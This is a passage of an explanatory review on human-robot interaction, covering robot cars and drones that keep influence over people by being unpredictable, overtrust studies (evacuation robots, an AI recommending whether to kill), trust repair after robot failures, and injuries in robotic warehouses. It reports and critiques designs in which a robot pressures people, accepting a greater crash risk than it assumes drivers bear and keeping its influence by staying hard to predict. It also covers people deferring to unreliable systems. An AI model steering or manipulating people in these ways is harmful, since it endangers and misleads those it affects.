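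In a test of the full method, 20 people drove alongside three versions of a robot car. One used the older method, one added random noise to the older method's actions, and one used the full method, which planned with changing strategies and rules. Each person had 30 encounters with each version on a highway and 30 at an intersection, 180 in all. In both settings, people made less progress with the full method than with either of the other versions (p < 0.001). In one example from the paper, the car still crossed an intersection first after 30 encounters. People soon found ways around the car with random noise, as they did with the older method.

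The p-values for reversing time and progress assume that the encounters are independent, but the encounters came from only 11 and 20 people, so the results are less certain than they look.

### Where influence and safety part

At the intersection, the full method also led to fewer collisions than the other two, so keeping its influence made the car safer there. On the highway, the full method led to about as many collisions as the noisy version. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that people have clear expectations at an intersection about who goes first, whereas on a highway they can weave between lanes to get past.

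The drone test measured who gave way, not how close the drone came to anyone. A drone that sometimes waits until the last moment to give way will at times come closer than one that always keeps the same distance. It also keeps its influence by being hard to predict, and drivers rated the full method's car as harder to predict than the others. Most researchers who work on trust want robots to be predictable. Pagliarani and colleagues, for example, consider a robot trustworthy only if people can anticipate what it will do. Someone who cannot tell whether a drone will stop may wait for it, as its designers intend, but may also misjudge it and step into its path.

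The robot car's objective is not a safety objective either. Its reward rises as the driver slows down, with no lower limit, so the car earns more when the driver has stopped in a highway lane than when the driver is travelling at a sensible speed. Sagheb and colleagues describe the aim as making an aggressive driver slow down, which a designer could express by penalising only speeds above the limit. The car also loses 10 points for a collision but assumes that the driver loses 100, so in a standoff it can accept a greater risk of crashing than it assumes the driver can.

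A robot's loss of influence over people can be harmless. For example, a driver who has learned exactly when a robot car will merge may change lanes early and never have to brake. The loss becomes dangerous if the robot's safety depends on people responding as they did before. A method like SLIDE, or a margin based on past prediction errors, may leave too little room if the data came from people who had never encountered the robot.

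### Following a robot that has made mistakes

People can also adapt too little and rely on a robot more than its performance justifies. In the best-known demonstration, Robinette, Li and colleagues (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016) had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room and then staged a fire. Half of the 26 people in the main test had just seen the robot guide them badly. It could lead them into the wrong room and drive in a circle twice before finding the right one, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* When people opened the door a few minutes later, they found smoke in the hallway, an alarm sounding and the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of heading the other way, to the marked doorway they had come in through.

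Thirteen people is a small sample. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had guided them badly, there would be a 5 per cent chance that none of the 13 refused. The robot also pointed to a real exit, so following it was not clearly a mistake. The smaller follow-up tests are more worrying because some people followed the robot even when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most people did not take the safe route back to the entrance.

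The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment.

Later results were mixed. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports a virtual experiment in which remote participants could follow a robot to an exit on the right. Some of them saw a crowd running to the left. In one version a robot led the way, and in the other several robots stood along the route and pointed:

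| Earlier mistake by the robot | Crowd running the other way | Followed a robot that led | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75% | 27% |
| Yes | No | 60% | 19% |
| No | Yes | 45% | 2% |
| Yes | Yes | under 12% | 3% |

People were less willing to follow the leading robot after it had made a mistake, and even less willing when a crowd was going the other way. In 2016, everyone followed the robot even though it only pointed. Participants at a computer do not smell smoke, and those in a university building may follow a robot because they want to be helpful, so neither result is a good estimate of how people would behave in a real fire.

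Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, address part of this problem with a virtual-reality test. Before the emergency, the robot tells participants that they may go anywhere and use any exit, and has them practise doing so. It then makes two obvious navigation errors. When a gunman attacks, the robot leads participants away from exits that other people are using to escape. The researchers write that participants take the danger seriously and act much as people did in earlier physical tests, but they do not report what share followed the robot.

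People also give in to a robot whose reliability they cannot judge. In the first experiment of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people had to remember whether a briefly shown image had been marked as containing enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. They were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones. If they had reversed both equally often, accuracy would have dropped to about 46 per cent. Nobody told them which answers were correct, so they could not learn that the robot was responding at random.

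A home robot could cause harm in the same way by contradicting what someone remembers about their medicine. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants tended to side with a healthcare robot over a person's memory, and usually assumed the person had forgotten or overlooked something. They did so whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency.

When people see a robot fail, the loss of trust may not last. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and had them bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. After a failure, videos of the robot succeeding restored its perceived reliability without any apology or explanation. Participants saw only two such videos, which is weak evidence of reliability because a robot that fails three times in ten will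 still succeed twice in a row about half the time.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot arm that failed in every second one. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip it. Ratings of trust and intelligence fell less if the same failure recurred than if the failures varied, perhaps because people knew what to expect. Robots that acknowledged a failure got better ratings than robots that did not, even when the robot only apologised, said that something might have gone wrong and left the person to fix it. An apology can therefore preserve trust in a robot that is no more reliable than before. That did little harm in a puzzle, but it could be dangerous if people stopped checking the robot's work.

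### Warehouse robots and the pace of work

People who work beside robots every day may have to adapt to the robots' speed. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found that warehouse robots were associated with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), severe injuries are those that keep someone off work, such as broken bones. Non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, after which people often move to lighter duties.

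Amazon's warehouse robots take over heavy lifting and long walks, which removes some of the most dangerous tasks, but the remaining work is more repetitive and much faster. Amazon workers wrote in online posts that their targets for picking items were in some cases two to three times as high as at sites without robots. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reports that the US workplace safety agency identified an ergonomic hazard soon after the robots arrived and recommended that workers rotate between jobs and get an extra break. Amazon tried some rotation but did not introduce it across its network. A safety filter on the robots could not prevent injuries from this repetitive, fast work, because they result from a production quota and can occur without any contact with a robot.

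Warehouses with robots may differ from others in many ways, so simply comparing the two groups cannot show what the robots caused. The working-paper version of the study (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) used a method called difference-in-differences-in-differences. Suppose minor injuries rise from 4 to 7 per 100 workers at sites that introduce robots, and from 4 to 5 at other sites over the same years. If all the sites would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the robots account for 2 of the 3 extra injuries per 100 workers.

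That condition fails if, for example, the sites with robots also became stricter about recording injuries. A third comparison, such as between busy and quiet weeks, helps to check this. If robots seem to add 3 injuries in busy weeks and 1 in quiet ones, stricter recording probably doesn't explain the gap, because it would apply all year. In the real data, the rise in non-severe injuries was especially sharp around Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise to the faster pace. The method cannot rule out some other change that came with the robots and matters mostly in busy weeks, such as more temporary staff.

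Earlier counts had suggested that robots made serious injuries more common. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) describes the news organisation Reveal's analysis of records from more than 150 warehouses, and warns that the analysis shows only a correlation. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a rate of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, more than 54 per cent higher than at its other sites.

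Much of the contradiction may come from how "serious" is defined. In a report on Amazon, the US Senate HELP Committee uses it for injuries that make someone miss work or move to modified duty. Many of the modified-duty injuries would count as non-severe in the newer study. Suppose 100 workers have 3 severe and 3 non-severe injuries a year. With robots, these would become 1.8 and 5.3, so the total would rise by nearly a fifth even though severe injuries fell. If the workers started with 5 severe injuries and 1 non-severe, the total would fall from 6 to 4.8. The total would rise by 54 per cent only if about four fifths of the injuries were non-severe at the start, so other differences between the sites may also have contributed.

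Amazon reports that its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time incidents in 2022. This is again a simple comparison, so the gap could reflect differences in buildings or products. The study by Burtch and colleagues is stronger evidence, but it cannot show what would happen if a warehouse installed robots and kept its old targets. It also leaves out unreported injuries and strain that takes years to become an injury.

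### How long the studies lasted

In the longest of Sagheb and colleagues' tests, each driver had 180 encounters, 60 with each version of the car. A commuter who met ten robot cars a day would reach that number in 18 days. The drone test had 50 crossings per person, and each evacuation experiment had a single emergency. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which people's trust in a small humanoid robot grew over repeated sessions, although its error rate stayed the same. Warehouse records cover several years, but they contain injury counts for each site, not data on how any one worker's behaviour changed.

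These experiments don't show whether an unpredictable robot would keep its influence for months. Someone who met the drone every day might learn that it always gives way eventually, and walk straight on. They might also start to avoid that part of the room, which would keep the drone moving but leave the person worse off. A driver could also learn from others how to get past a robot car before meeting one. Sagheb and colleagues tested one person at a time because each additional person adds a strategy and a set of rules for the robot to infer. They did not test whether drivers who learn to push past robot cars start to treat human drivers the same way.
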